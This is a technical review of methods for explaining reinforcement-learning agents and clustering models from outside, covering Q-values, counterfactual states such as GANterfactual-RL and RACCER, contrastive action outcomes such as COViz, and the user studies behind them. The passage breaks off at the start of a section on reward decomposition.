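# Explaining black-box learning systems from outside: counterfactuals, examples, visualisations, text and interaction

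## Black-box learners and what an outside explanation can use

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It dates from the 1970s, when programs such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, could explain their advice by printing the rules they had applied. Most systems that learn from data have no such rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and even its designers cannot tell from those numbers why it produced a particular output. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, calls a system a black box when a person either cannot understand its internal mechanisms or has no access to them.

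Anyone explaining a black-box system has to work from outside, by changing its inputs, comparing its choices with the alternatives, looking up past cases or drawing pictures of what it does. Most of these techniques began with classifiers, which take one input, such as an X-ray, and return one label, such as "fracture". In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) trace this focus on classifiers to an explainability programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Two large families of learning system do not fit the classifier pattern. Reinforcement-learning agents make long chains of decisions and learn from rewards, while unsupervised algorithms look for structure in unlabelled data.

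### A car that chooses lanes

In this example, a program called the agent controls a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*: the car's lane, its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance to the exit. It then picks an *action*, which is to keep its lane, move left or move right. The simulator returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. The reward is 2 points for a step at full speed, 1 point for a slower step and 20 points for leaving at the right exit. Nobody tells the agent which lane is correct, so it tries different actions and collects points.

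What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.9. The car is now in the middle lane behind a lorry, with the exit three steps ahead. If it moves left and overtakes, it earns 2, 2 and 2, but it misses the exit and the run ends. The return is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. If it moves right, it crawls for two steps and then takes the exit, earning 1, 1 and 20, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 16.2 = 18.1.

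Those two totals are *Q-values*. Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its *policy*, or usual behaviour. In real traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable, this is an average over what might happen. The policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is the record of one run: state, action, reward, next state, and so on to the end.

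A common way to learn Q-values is to correct them after every step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state, b is any action the agent could take there, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest step relative to the old estimate. If all the estimates start at zero, only the last action gets credit for the exit's 20 points after the first successful run. The two actions before it gain only from the single point that each earned. The next run passes some of the exit bonus back to the second-to-last action, and it takes further runs before the estimates favour the early move to the right.

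Q-values fit in a table when there are only a handful of states. Camera images produce far too many states for a table, so a neural network has to approximate the Q-values or the policy. One can still read out values such as 18.1 for right and 5.42 for left, but not how the network computed them. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) recount in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that astonished the commentators, David Silver of DeepMind reportedly had no insight into it until he went through the program's actual calculations.

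### Clusters and vectors

Suppose we have unlabelled recordings of ten thousand motorway drives. A *clustering* algorithm sorts them into groups of similar drives. The best-known one, k-means, starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns each drive to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its drives, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The output is a group number for each drive.

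A *representation* is even less tangible. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) describes it as a function f: X → H, from a space X of meaningful features to a "latent" space H. Each drive goes in as speeds and positions and comes out as a vector of perhaps fifty numbers, with similar drives ideally getting vectors that are close together. The individual numbers in this vector have no names, unlike the outputs of a medical classifier, such as the probability of death with and without treatment.

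### Why a labelled classifier is easier

In the lane example, the reason for moving right lies three steps in the future, and the move loses points at first. A method borrowed from classifiers might correctly identify the lorry and the distance to the exit as influences on the choice. Baier and colleagues point out that such methods do not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent plans to deal with what follows.

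An agent's states also depend on one another. The car is in the right lane now because it moved there a moment ago. Standard supervised learning, which trains classifiers, instead assumes that examples are independent draws from one source. Treating one of an agent's steps as a standalone case therefore leaves out part of its cause. Dazeley and colleagues also see an opportunity here, because the links between action and next state supply causal material that a classifier's separate cases lack. They add that everyone knows a classifier aims to get the right answer, whereas bystanders may not know what an agent is trying to maximise.

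Clusters are difficult to explain for a different reason: there is no correct answer to compare them with. When a classifier labels a healthy bone as fractured, one can ask why it made that error. Group 3 is neither true nor false, and another run of the algorithm may draw its border elsewhere. The explainer therefore has to work out what membership of group 3 means before explaining why this drive belongs to it. The survey *Interpretable Clustering* (2024) describes the effort to make clustering explainable as "still in its infancy".

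### What the explainer can get at

The weakest useful form of access is being able to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. This is enough to delete the lorry from the state, run the policy again and check whether the action changes. One can also collect many input-output pairs and train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent. Someone with only a log of past drives has less access, because they cannot use it to check what the agent would do in a state that never occurred.

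Inputs and outputs show what the car would do, but not what would happen next. To find that out, an explainer needs a *simulator* that can restart from a chosen state, which is impossible on a real motorway. The explainer can place the simulated car behind the lorry, force it to overtake, let the policy drive on, and add up the rewards. Averaging the totals over many repetitions gives an estimate of Q(s, left) without access to the agent's internals.

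If the agent exposes its own *Q-values*, the explainer can use them to compare actions directly. A wide gap between the values of the best and worst actions also shows that the choice matters, which makes the moment worth showing to a user. But Q-values are the agent's forecasts, and they can be wrong. If roadworks have closed the exit and the agent never met roadworks in training, it may still report 18.1 for moving right. That number accurately explains the agent's choice but wrongly predicts the result. Some agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-values to report.

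*Training data* also make it possible to trace a behaviour back to the experience that produced it. Explaining a clustering requires them, because a cluster is a grouping of the training data. *Gradients* are the derivatives of an output with respect to each input number. They show in one pass how sensitive Q(s, right) is to every pixel, whereas probing from outside would take thousands of queries. Computing them requires the network's weights and a network smooth enough to differentiate.

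A method presented as "black-box" may need much more than inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a technique by Topin and Veloso that condenses a policy into a graph of typical situations. Building the graph requires the policy, a value function and recorded interactions. Another technique, by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, relies on extra models trained alongside the agent, so it can't be used on an agent that is already trained. Bekkemoen observes that explaining a trained agent generally requires less access to its internals but more access to its environment. Part of the confusion is that "black box" can mean either a system whose owner keeps it closed or one whose contents are open but not understood, and gradients are available only in the second case.

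### Kinds of explanation and two ways to judge them

A *post hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a system that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is to make the system readable by design, for example by learning the policy as a short decision tree. Of the 189 studies that Bekkemoen reviewed, 112 contain post hoc methods. These methods are attractive because they leave the agent and its performance unchanged. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as a single lane change, and a *global* explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole.

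Unlike a readable tree that is itself the policy, a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the policy, so its *faithfulness* matters. Faithfulness is how far an explanation agrees with what determines the behaviour. Bekkemoen notes that researchers use this word and the related term "fidelity" inconsistently. For an imitation model, they often measure the share of states in which the copy picks the same action as the original. This is a fairly weak test, because the copy can pick the same action for different reasons. Written explanations have no such simple score, so researchers have had to devise separate tests.

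*Simulatability* is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. An explanation can be simulatable without being faithful. Suppose that on the test roads slow lorries appear mostly near exits. A user who has read "the car moves right when it is behind a lorry" will predict most lane changes correctly but be wrong about their cause, and will make wrong predictions on a road with lorries and no exits. Conversely, a printout of every weight in the network is faithful but doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do.

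### Which question calls for which explanation

Bekkemoen distinguishes six questions that people ask an agent. The questions call for different explanations and differ in the access needed to answer them.

| Question | Asked of the car | Kind of explanation | Access that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | How does it drive in general? | Global: selected scenes, a diagram or a simpler copy of the policy | Recorded drives |
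| What will it do? | Where will it be in ten steps? | A predicted trajectory | Simulator |
| Why did it do that? | Why did it move right? | Local: the inputs that mattered, or the outcome expected | Chosen inputs and outputs; for outcomes, Q-values or a simulator |
| Why not something else? | Why didn't it overtake? | Contrastive: two actions and what follows from each | Q-values or a simulator |
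| What if? | What would it do without the lorry? | Counterfactual: the policy's response to a changed state | Chosen inputs and outputs |
| How could it be otherwise? | What would have to differ for it to overtake? | Counterfactual: a change of state that alters the action | Chosen inputs and outputs |

These categories overlap. "Why didn't it overtake?" has one good answer about consequences (it would have missed the exit) and another about circumstances (with no exit ahead, it would have overtaken). Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, remark that to ask this type of question, a user needs an opinion about what the agent should have done, and that no explanation will mean much if the question is poor.

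### Reactive, proactive and interactive

Explanations also vary in timing and control. Here, a *reactive* explanation follows an output, an event or a single request, and ends the exchange. A *proactive* explanation comes before a predicted failure or a surprising action, for example when the car announces that it will drop behind the lorry because the exit is near. Baier and colleagues list when to explain among the field's open problems, since an agent that acts over time can treat explaining as one more action.

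An *interactive* explanation develops over several turns, and the user's questions or edits decide what comes next. It need not be a chat, since *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that a person can ask by pointing at something on a screen and get a picture as the answer. Working systems that explain through dialogue were still few and at an early stage when *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reviewed them.

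Krajna and colleagues instead use "reactive" and "proactive" to describe the content of an explanation. They call "a pedestrian appeared" a reactive answer to "why did the car stop?" because it refers only to the present, and "it would have run the pedestrian over" a proactive answer because it refers to the future. By the definitions above, both are reactive, since both come after the car has stopped.

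A third usage comes from *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021), which borrows its levels from the study of animal behaviour. At the lowest level, a vervet monkey that sees a snake raises the alarm automatically, with no motive behind the call. Explanations at this level, called zero-order or "reactive", cover only how the current inputs led to the output. In a companion paper, Dazeley and colleagues call the same level "reaction" and place most existing research there. The first-order level adds the agent's disposition, meaning its goals and beliefs. The second adds its predictions of what others intend, and higher levels add its beliefs about what others expect of it. A separate "meta" level covers how the system produced the explanation.

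Dazeley and colleagues use the example of the fatal collision between a self-driving Uber test car and a pedestrian. The car might have failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, kept to the right lane for an approaching exit, assumed that the pedestrian was giving way, or assumed that the pedestrian expected it to drive on. These possible explanations climb the ladder roughly rung by rung, and each sounds reasonable. But the preliminary findings cited in a footnote suggest a different cause. The system had detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and had determined, with 1.3 seconds left, that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was not enabled. An explainer who looked only at how the car perceived and reasoned about the pedestrian would have missed this.

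### The field in 2026

Saulières's October 2026 survey is the broadest recent review of explainable reinforcement learning, covering more than 250 papers. It includes papers only up to 2024, so it leaves out the newest work with language models. Saulières sorts the literature by what each method explains and finds 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. The 176 include some work that aimed at better performance and happened to produce a readable policy.

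Saulières suspects that the imbalance comes from work on classifiers, where researchers explain either one decision or the entire model. An agent also acts in sequences, which fall between the two. A passenger would probably ask about a sequence, such as how the car came to miss the exit on this trip. The methods for explaining single actions also show the influence of work on classifiers. The most common ones highlight the important parts of an image, so they work only when the agent's state is an image. Only five works construct a changed state in which the agent would have acted differently.

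There is less evidence that these explanations are useful than the number of methods suggests. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field, 55 report a study with users, so more than three quarters do not test whether their explanations help anyone. The same number, 55, compare their explanations with those of another method.

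## Counterfactual states: the smallest change that alters the agent's action

One way to explain why an agent did not act differently is to change its situation until it does. The idea entered machine learning as a way to explain decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is turned down by a bank on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant then knows what would need to change without having to understand the bank's model.

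### The search for a nearby input

Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and y′ the output the applicant wanted. Wachter and colleagues look for a new input x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is large when the model's output is far from y′, and the second measures how far x′ has moved from x. The weight λ balances the two. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. If f is a neural network, the usual training software can solve for x′ by adjusting the input while keeping the network's weights fixed.

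The choice of distance d has a large effect on the answer. Wachter and colleagues recommend

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD (median absolute deviation) measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. Changing a feature by its typical variation therefore costs 1, whatever its units. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers in which a few features change and the rest stay put.

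They tried several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an admission test. One student had a grade average of 3.7, a test score of 48 and an above-average prediction, and they asked what would bring the prediction down to average. A plain squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. For the same student and network, the weighted distance kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the test score to 32.4.

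### From an applicant to an agent

For an agent, the state takes the place of the application and the action takes the place of the decision. Given a state s in which the policy chooses a, and another action a′, the task is to find

$$\min_{s'}\; d(s,s') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(s')=a'$$

(For a clustering algorithm, a change of group would take the place of a change of action.)

A user might ask why the car that moved right didn't overtake. To measure a change to the state, the search divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, in this example 5 steps for the distance to the exit and 10 km/h for the car's speed, and adds the results. The policy would overtake if the exit were eight steps away instead of three, a change of size 5/5 = 1. It would also overtake if the exit were seven steps away and the car were going 10 km/h faster, a change of size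 4/5 + 10/10 = 1.8. The search returns the state with the smaller change, which gives the explanation "with the exit eight steps away, the car would have overtaken".

Researchers score such explanations on several properties:

- *Validity*: the agent really does choose a′ in s′. For a batch of explanations, the score is the share for which this holds.
- *Proximity*: s′ is close to s overall.
- *Sparsity*: few features change. The figures below give the share that changes, so lower is better, though some authors report the share that stays the same.
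- *Plausibility*: s′ could actually occur.

Whether people find high-scoring explanations more helpful is a separate matter.

Plausibility is hardest to achieve when the state is an image. Many image classifiers change their answer after changes too small for a person to notice, and attackers exploit this. Wachter and colleagues point out that creating such an attack and finding a counterfactual explanation are essentially the same minimisation problem. The altered image is valid and very close to the original, but a person learns nothing from it. Searching directly over the pixels of a game screen has the same problem, so the search must be restricted to images that look like screens from the game.

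### Redrawing the game screen

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. The idea comes from an earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). The method needs access to the agent's network, which it splits into two parts. The first condenses the screen s into a vector z, and the second turns z into π(z), a probability for each action.

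They then train a separate pair of networks to redraw screens. An encoder E condenses the screen into 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the screen from those numbers together with the agent's action probabilities:

$$G\big(E(s),\,\pi(z)\big)\approx s$$

The method alters the action probabilities and has the generator draw the screen that goes with them. Without a further constraint, the generator learns to ignore the probabilities, because E(s) can contain everything needed to redraw the screen. Olson and colleagues therefore add a third network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict the action probabilities from E(s). They train the encoder to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible. E(s) then retains the scenery but loses whatever bears on the agent's choice, which the generator has to get from π(z).

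That leaves the choice of new probabilities. Simply setting a′ to 100% can give unconvincing pictures, because the agent's real outputs seldom look like that. Olson and colleagues instead train a further network to compress z into a vector w, in a space where small moves still land on realistic internal states of the agent. Starting from w₀, the compressed version of the actual state, they minimise

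$$\|w-w_0\|^2+\log\big(1-\pi(D(w),a')\big)$$

where D turns w back into a z. The two terms do the same jobs as in the loan example: one keeps w near its starting point and the other makes a′ more likely. The result gives new action probabilities, and the generator draws the counterfactual screen from these and the original E(s).

In one counterfactual state for the shooting game Space Invaders, one enemy is missing, and the agent's action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right". Other generated screens contained errors. For the game Seaquest, the generator drew two submarines, although no screen in its training data had more than one.

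Olson and colleagues ran two studies with people who were not experts in machine learning. In the first, 30 participants rated Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, counterfactual screens averaged 4.00, and counterfactual screens from a stripped-down version of the method averaged 1.93.

In the second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from a flawed one that could not see its own ship. The two agents scored about equally well. Participants watched a video of each and guessed which was flawed, then studied ten screens per agent, each with an explanation, and guessed again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw the nearest real screen, out of 25 million recorded ones, on which the agent had taken a different action.

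| Explanation shown | Correct after the video | Correct after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual | 57% | 90% |
| Nearest recorded screen | 63% | 47% |

The fall in the second group was not statistically significant, but the recorded screens clearly didn't help. Even among 25 million recorded screens, there was often none close to the one being explained, so aliens appeared or vanished for no relevant reason. In the first group, 60% could also say what the flaw was, which none of them could do after the video. The clue was that the ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's counterfactuals.

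### Translating between sets of states

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) found that this method has a serious weakness, because its training does not check that the agent would choose a′ when shown the finished picture. They fed the pictures back to five agents, and only 17% to 28% of them produced the intended action, so most were not counterfactuals by the definition above. The pictures could still expose the blind agent, because for that task a user only had to notice which object never changed.

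Their own method needs no access to the network, only a large set of states labelled with the action that the agent chose in each. They sort the states into one group per action. Explaining "why not left?" then becomes a matter of translating a state from, say, the "up" group into the "left" group, much as image software can turn a horse into a zebra while leaving the meadow alone. They use an existing translation system, StarGAN, in which a generator G takes a state and a target action and draws a new state. Three demands shape its training:

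- A discriminator tries to tell drawn states from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- The discriminator also learns to predict which action the agent takes in a state, and the generator learns to draw states for which it predicts a′.
- Translating the new state back to the original action must restore the original state. The penalty is the difference ‖s − G(G(s,a′),a)‖₁, which discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

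A trained agent visits the same states repeatedly and uses some actions far more than others, so Huber and colleagues remove duplicate states from the data and even out the number of states for each action. For one Pacman agent, skipping this preparation lowered validity from 59% to 45%.

Across the same five agents, validity was much better than before, at 46% to 70%, but 30% to 54% of the explanations were still false. One likely reason is that the generator trains against the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action, not against the agent itself. The test may also be harsh on both methods, because Huber and colleagues gave the agents the same counterfactual frame four times, whereas the agents normally see the last four frames, which show movement.

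Participants in their user study had a harder task than spotting a blind agent. They trained three Pacman agents on different rewards, so that one pursued edible blue ghosts, one went for power pills and one simply stayed alive. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, scoring up to three points.

| Group | Participants | Average score (out of 3) |
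|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Method of Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is large, but the exclusion rules may account for some of it. Each group started with 30 people, and one rule removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual. That rule could only affect the groups that had counterfactuals, so it may have left those groups with more careful participants.

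The gain did not carry over to choosing which of two agents to send to score points or to survive, where the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also takes knowledge of the game. The cautious agent survived about nine times as long as the ghost hunter but scored less than half as many points, and people tend to assume that surviving longer means scoring higher. Participants were no more satisfied with the counterfactuals either. Those who saw none rated their material 3.77 out of 5, against 3.20 in the group with the older method, and some people in both counterfactual groups complained of visual glitches.

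### Near in features, far in steps

Both methods look for a state that resembles the original. For a loan applicant, a similar state is reasonably likely to be easy to reach, but an agent moves between states by taking actions, and two states that look alike can be many actions apart.

In a simple grid world, the state might consist of the agent's row, its column and whether it holds a key. The agent stands at a locked door without the key and walks away, and a user asks why it didn't open the door. It would have chosen "open" if it held the key. That counterfactual state differs in only one feature, the fewest possible, but the key is six squares away, so the agent would need twelve steps to fetch it and return. If there were an unlocked side door one row up and one column across, the agent would choose "open" there too. That state differs in two features but is only two steps away, so a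 search for the nearest counterfactual would return it rather than the first state if distance were measured in steps instead of changed features.

The better answer depends on the user's purpose. The missing key better explains why the agent didn't open this door, however long the walk. The side door is the more useful answer for a user who wants to get the agent to open a door soon.

A counterfactual state may be impossible to reach from the original one. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give a chess example in which a standard method for classifiers returns a position very like the original, but one that no sequence of legal moves can reach from it. They also note that the surroundings may change by chance before someone brings about the recommended state, just as a bank may raise its income threshold while the applicant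 is saving up.

### Searching through actions instead of features

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) introduces a method that addresses these criticisms. The method searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from s to a state where the agent chooses a′, so it needs a simulator that can start from s. It scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be low.

*Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

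*Fidelity* concerns how likely the agent would be to take this route itself. This is a narrower idea than the faithfulness of an explanation. With P(aₜ|sₜ) as the probability of each action, calculated from the agent's Q-values, the score is

$$F = 1-\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose an agent always prefers a blue key to a red one. The explanation "it would have gone to the door if it had collected the red key" may be true, but it describes a situation this agent would not reach by its own choices. Multiplying the step probabilities also penalises long routes. Twelve steps with a probability of 90% each give 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, so F is 0.72.

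*Stochastic certainty* measures how reliably the agent chooses a′ after following the sequence. RACCER replays the sequence several times in the simulator and subtracts from 1 the fraction of replays in which the agent chooses a′. If it does so in eight replays out of ten, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three. To minimise it, RACCER grows a tree with s at the root. In each round it moves down the tree to a promising or little-explored state, tries every action there, scores the new states and passes the scores back up. After 300 rounds it discards every state in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the best of the rest. Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER as usable with any agent, but the fidelity score requires Q-values or some substitute, so RACCER needs more than the agent's inputs and outputs.

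The RACCER paper compares its method with GANterfactual-RL on a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon and where trees and walls can grow back in its way. All the states RACCER returned were valid and realistic, while 58% of GANterfactual-RL's were valid and 76% were realistic. Much of this result follows from RACCER's design, which discards invalid states and uses a simulator that cannot produce impossible ones. GANterfactual-RL was also being used outside its speciality, which is images.

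RACCER's weakness was that it found an answer in only 75% of cases. But in about two thirds of the failures, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. For instance, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never has a reason to go left. Finding nothing is then correct, and arguably less misleading than showing a situation that cannot arise.

For the user study, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants saw ten explained states for each of two agents and then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations, a direct test of simulatability. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GANterfactual-RL, a small but statistically significant difference. The study had no group without explanations, so the results don't show whether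 either method helps more than just watching the agent.

Participants also had to say which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. They were right in 53% of cases with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, where guessing would give 50%. As with Pacman, people learned something about the agents but couldn't use it to pick the right one.

### Bike sharing in 2026

These experiments all used games or small grids. In August 2026, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic released a software library, EARL, and tried it on a more realistic task (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*). A self-adaptive system, such as the cooling of a data centre, adjusts its own behaviour as conditions change. The task was a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, cut down to five stations. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of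 day and the number of bikes at each station. For each action, the agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten. It loses 100 points for each bike a station is short and 0.01 for each bike moved.

The library contains four methods. The first is GANterfactual-RL, adapted to take lists of numbers instead of images, and the second is RACCER with its original tree search. The other two keep RACCER's three scores but replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of action sequences over many generations. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present for what could happen next to produce a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for what would have had to happen differently. The first kind of explanation is like "if you earn more, you will get the loan",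 and the second is like "if you had earned more, you would have got it". The two are equivalent for a classifier but require different searches for an agent.

Gajcin and colleagues picked 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a great deal and generated explanations with each method.

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14 to 16 hours | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
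| RACCER, tree search | none | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

All four found an answer for 99% of the states, and they barely differed in proximity. In practice, users must choose between instant answers that require long preparation and are impossible nearly a fifth of the time, and answers that are always possible but take half a minute or more. A three-minute wait may be too long for an operator who has just seen the system behave oddly.

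The success rate is less impressive because the criteria were lenient. Any change of action counted, even sending six bikes instead of seven. The plausibility test checked only that no station's stock, loans or shortage exceeded its capacity, so a state in which the total number of bikes had doubled could pass.

The column on changed features is the most troubling for anyone who has to read these explanations. Even the best figure, 31% of 38 features, means about twelve changes at once, and the worst means 26. This is partly because the counterfactual states have to be reachable. The simulation has to run for a while to get to a different state, and meanwhile the weather, the demand and the stock at every station change too. The user gets a state that could really occur but can't tell which of the changes altered the agent's action. The study didn't test the explanations on users, which Gajcin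 and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Choosing among many valid answers

Some methods for classifiers offer a partial remedy for the twelve changes. They restore features to their original values one at a time, for as long as the new decision holds, which leaves a short list of changes that matter. But the resulting state may be impossible, such as a rainy day with the bike demand of a sunny one. Making a counterfactual sparser can therefore make it less plausible, and no choice of weights removes this conflict.

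Most decisions also have many valid counterfactuals, and the studies above used a formula to choose between them. Olson and colleagues picked the action that needed the largest change, because smaller changes were often invisible on the screen. Huber and colleagues showed a single counterfactual per state to avoid overloading people. Each choice is sensible, but the user sees only one of the ways the policy depends on the state.

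The law-school network shows how this can mislead. For the two Black students in the example, whose predictions were below average, the counterfactual changed both the test score and the race, showing that the prediction depended on race. For the white students, only the test score changed. A white student who saw only that explanation might wrongly conclude that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can show that a feature matters but never that it doesn't, and they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

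The same warning applies to the ship that never moved in Space Invaders. One counterfactual with a stationary ship proves nothing, since the search may have found a smaller change elsewhere. Ten of them make a reasonable case when compared with a normal agent's counterfactuals, in which the ship does move.

### From one state to a whole policy

A counterfactual state shows one point at which the agent's action changes. Several of them can suggest what matters to an agent's decisions, as they did for the Pacman players, but a person has to generalise from them. That person can understand individual states and still misjudge the agent's overall behaviour, as the choice between agents showed.

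Gajcin and Dusparic argue in their survey that existing methods explain only a single action, although a driverless taxi's passengers are more likely to ask about a whole route. These methods also change only the features of the current state, which may not be the cause of the action. If the taxi takes a detour to pick up a second passenger, the useful counterfactual changes its goal: if it had been heading only for the first passenger's destination, it would have gone straight there. They propose counterfactuals that vary goals, priorities, outside events or social expectations, and that explain plans or whole policies as well as actions. They leave open how to generate these counterfactuals, and the four methods in the 2026 library still change states and explain a single action.

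A counterfactual state also doesn't show the consequences of the action, such as the 20 points the lane-changing car would have lost by overtaking. Showing them requires keeping the state the same and changing the action. Saulières counts six works in which researchers do this by comparing an agent's actual sequence with an alternative one.

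## Counterfactual actions: what would have followed from another choice

Another way to explain why the car didn't overtake is to keep the road the same and compare what would follow from overtaking and from not overtaking. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to do this for an agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster.

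The agent works only with coordinates and penalties, which mean little to a user. The method therefore uses classifiers to translate states into concepts such as "next to the forest", and actions into good or bad outcomes such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up. The agent's plan is the *fact*, and the user's alternative is the *foil*. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, simulates both. The explanation then lists the consequences unique to the fact, or those unique to each.

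Playing out the foil takes a complete policy, and the user has named only a couple of moves. Van der Waa and colleagues build one by adding a bonus to the agent's values:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

Q_t holds the learned values, and Q_I gives the actions the user asked about a bonus slightly larger than they should need to beat the agent's own choice. The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the starting state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). If σ is 2 steps, the bonus falls to 37% of its full strength after two steps and almost to zero after six. The simulated agent therefore starts by following the user's plan and gradually returns to its usual behaviour.

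In a pilot survey, 82 people chose between pairs of ready-made explanations for this grid. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The best next move was usually obvious, so an explanation of that move alone may have seemed pointless. The survey did not test what people understood.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), an agent also learns during training which future states to expect after each action. Subtracting the expectations for the second-best action from those for the best gives the contrast between them. In small problems, one can rebuild the agent's Q-values from these expectations to check that both belong to the same agent. The contrasts were fuzzier with a deep network.

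### Two cars on one road

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses video to compare the outcome of an agent's chosen action with that of an alternative. Its method, COViz, runs an agent on a simulated motorway. In each state, it forces the agent's second-ranked action, lets the agent drive on for a few steps, then resets the simulator and continues with the agent's top-ranked action. In the video, the agent's car is green and a red rectangle marks the counterfactual car. The rectangle starts around the green car and moves away as their paths diverge.

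A drive contains many such pairs, and most are dull. To pick the important ones, COViz compares the states in which the two futures end:

$$\mathrm{Im}(s)=\big|V(s^{p}_{k})-V(s^{q}_{k})\big|$$

V(s) is the return the agent expects from state s, p marks the chosen path, q marks the alternative, and k is the number of steps, which was seven in the user studies. Amitai and colleagues had also tried picking states with a large gap between the Q-values of the two actions. The large gap made the agent return to its original path at once, so the two videos looked almost identical.

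### Who drives after the forced action?

COViz forces one action and then returns control to the agent's policy. Q(s,a) follows the same convention, which can make an alternative look harmless. Suppose the exit is ten steps away instead of three. The explainer forces the car left for one step, and the policy steers it back in time to take the exit. In the video, overtaking appears to lose almost no reward. But if the user meant "overtake and stay in the left lane", the explainer has to keep the car there, and the car misses the exit and the 20 points.

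Both futures are correct, but they follow from different alternatives, so an explanation should state which one it simulated. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that changing a single action often has little effect or is easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. The fading bonus of van der Waa and colleagues is a compromise between forcing one action and forcing a sequence. A forced action can also put the agent in a situation it rarely encountered in training. If it then drives badly, the user may blame the action when the cause is the agent's inexperience.

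### Splitting the value by type of reward

A video shows where an action leads but not how much the agent cares about each part of the outcome. *Reward decomposition* supplies this when the total reward is a sum of meaningful parts. If C is the set of reward types, the Q-value splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

Take an agent that earns points for approaching a goal and loses points for danger:

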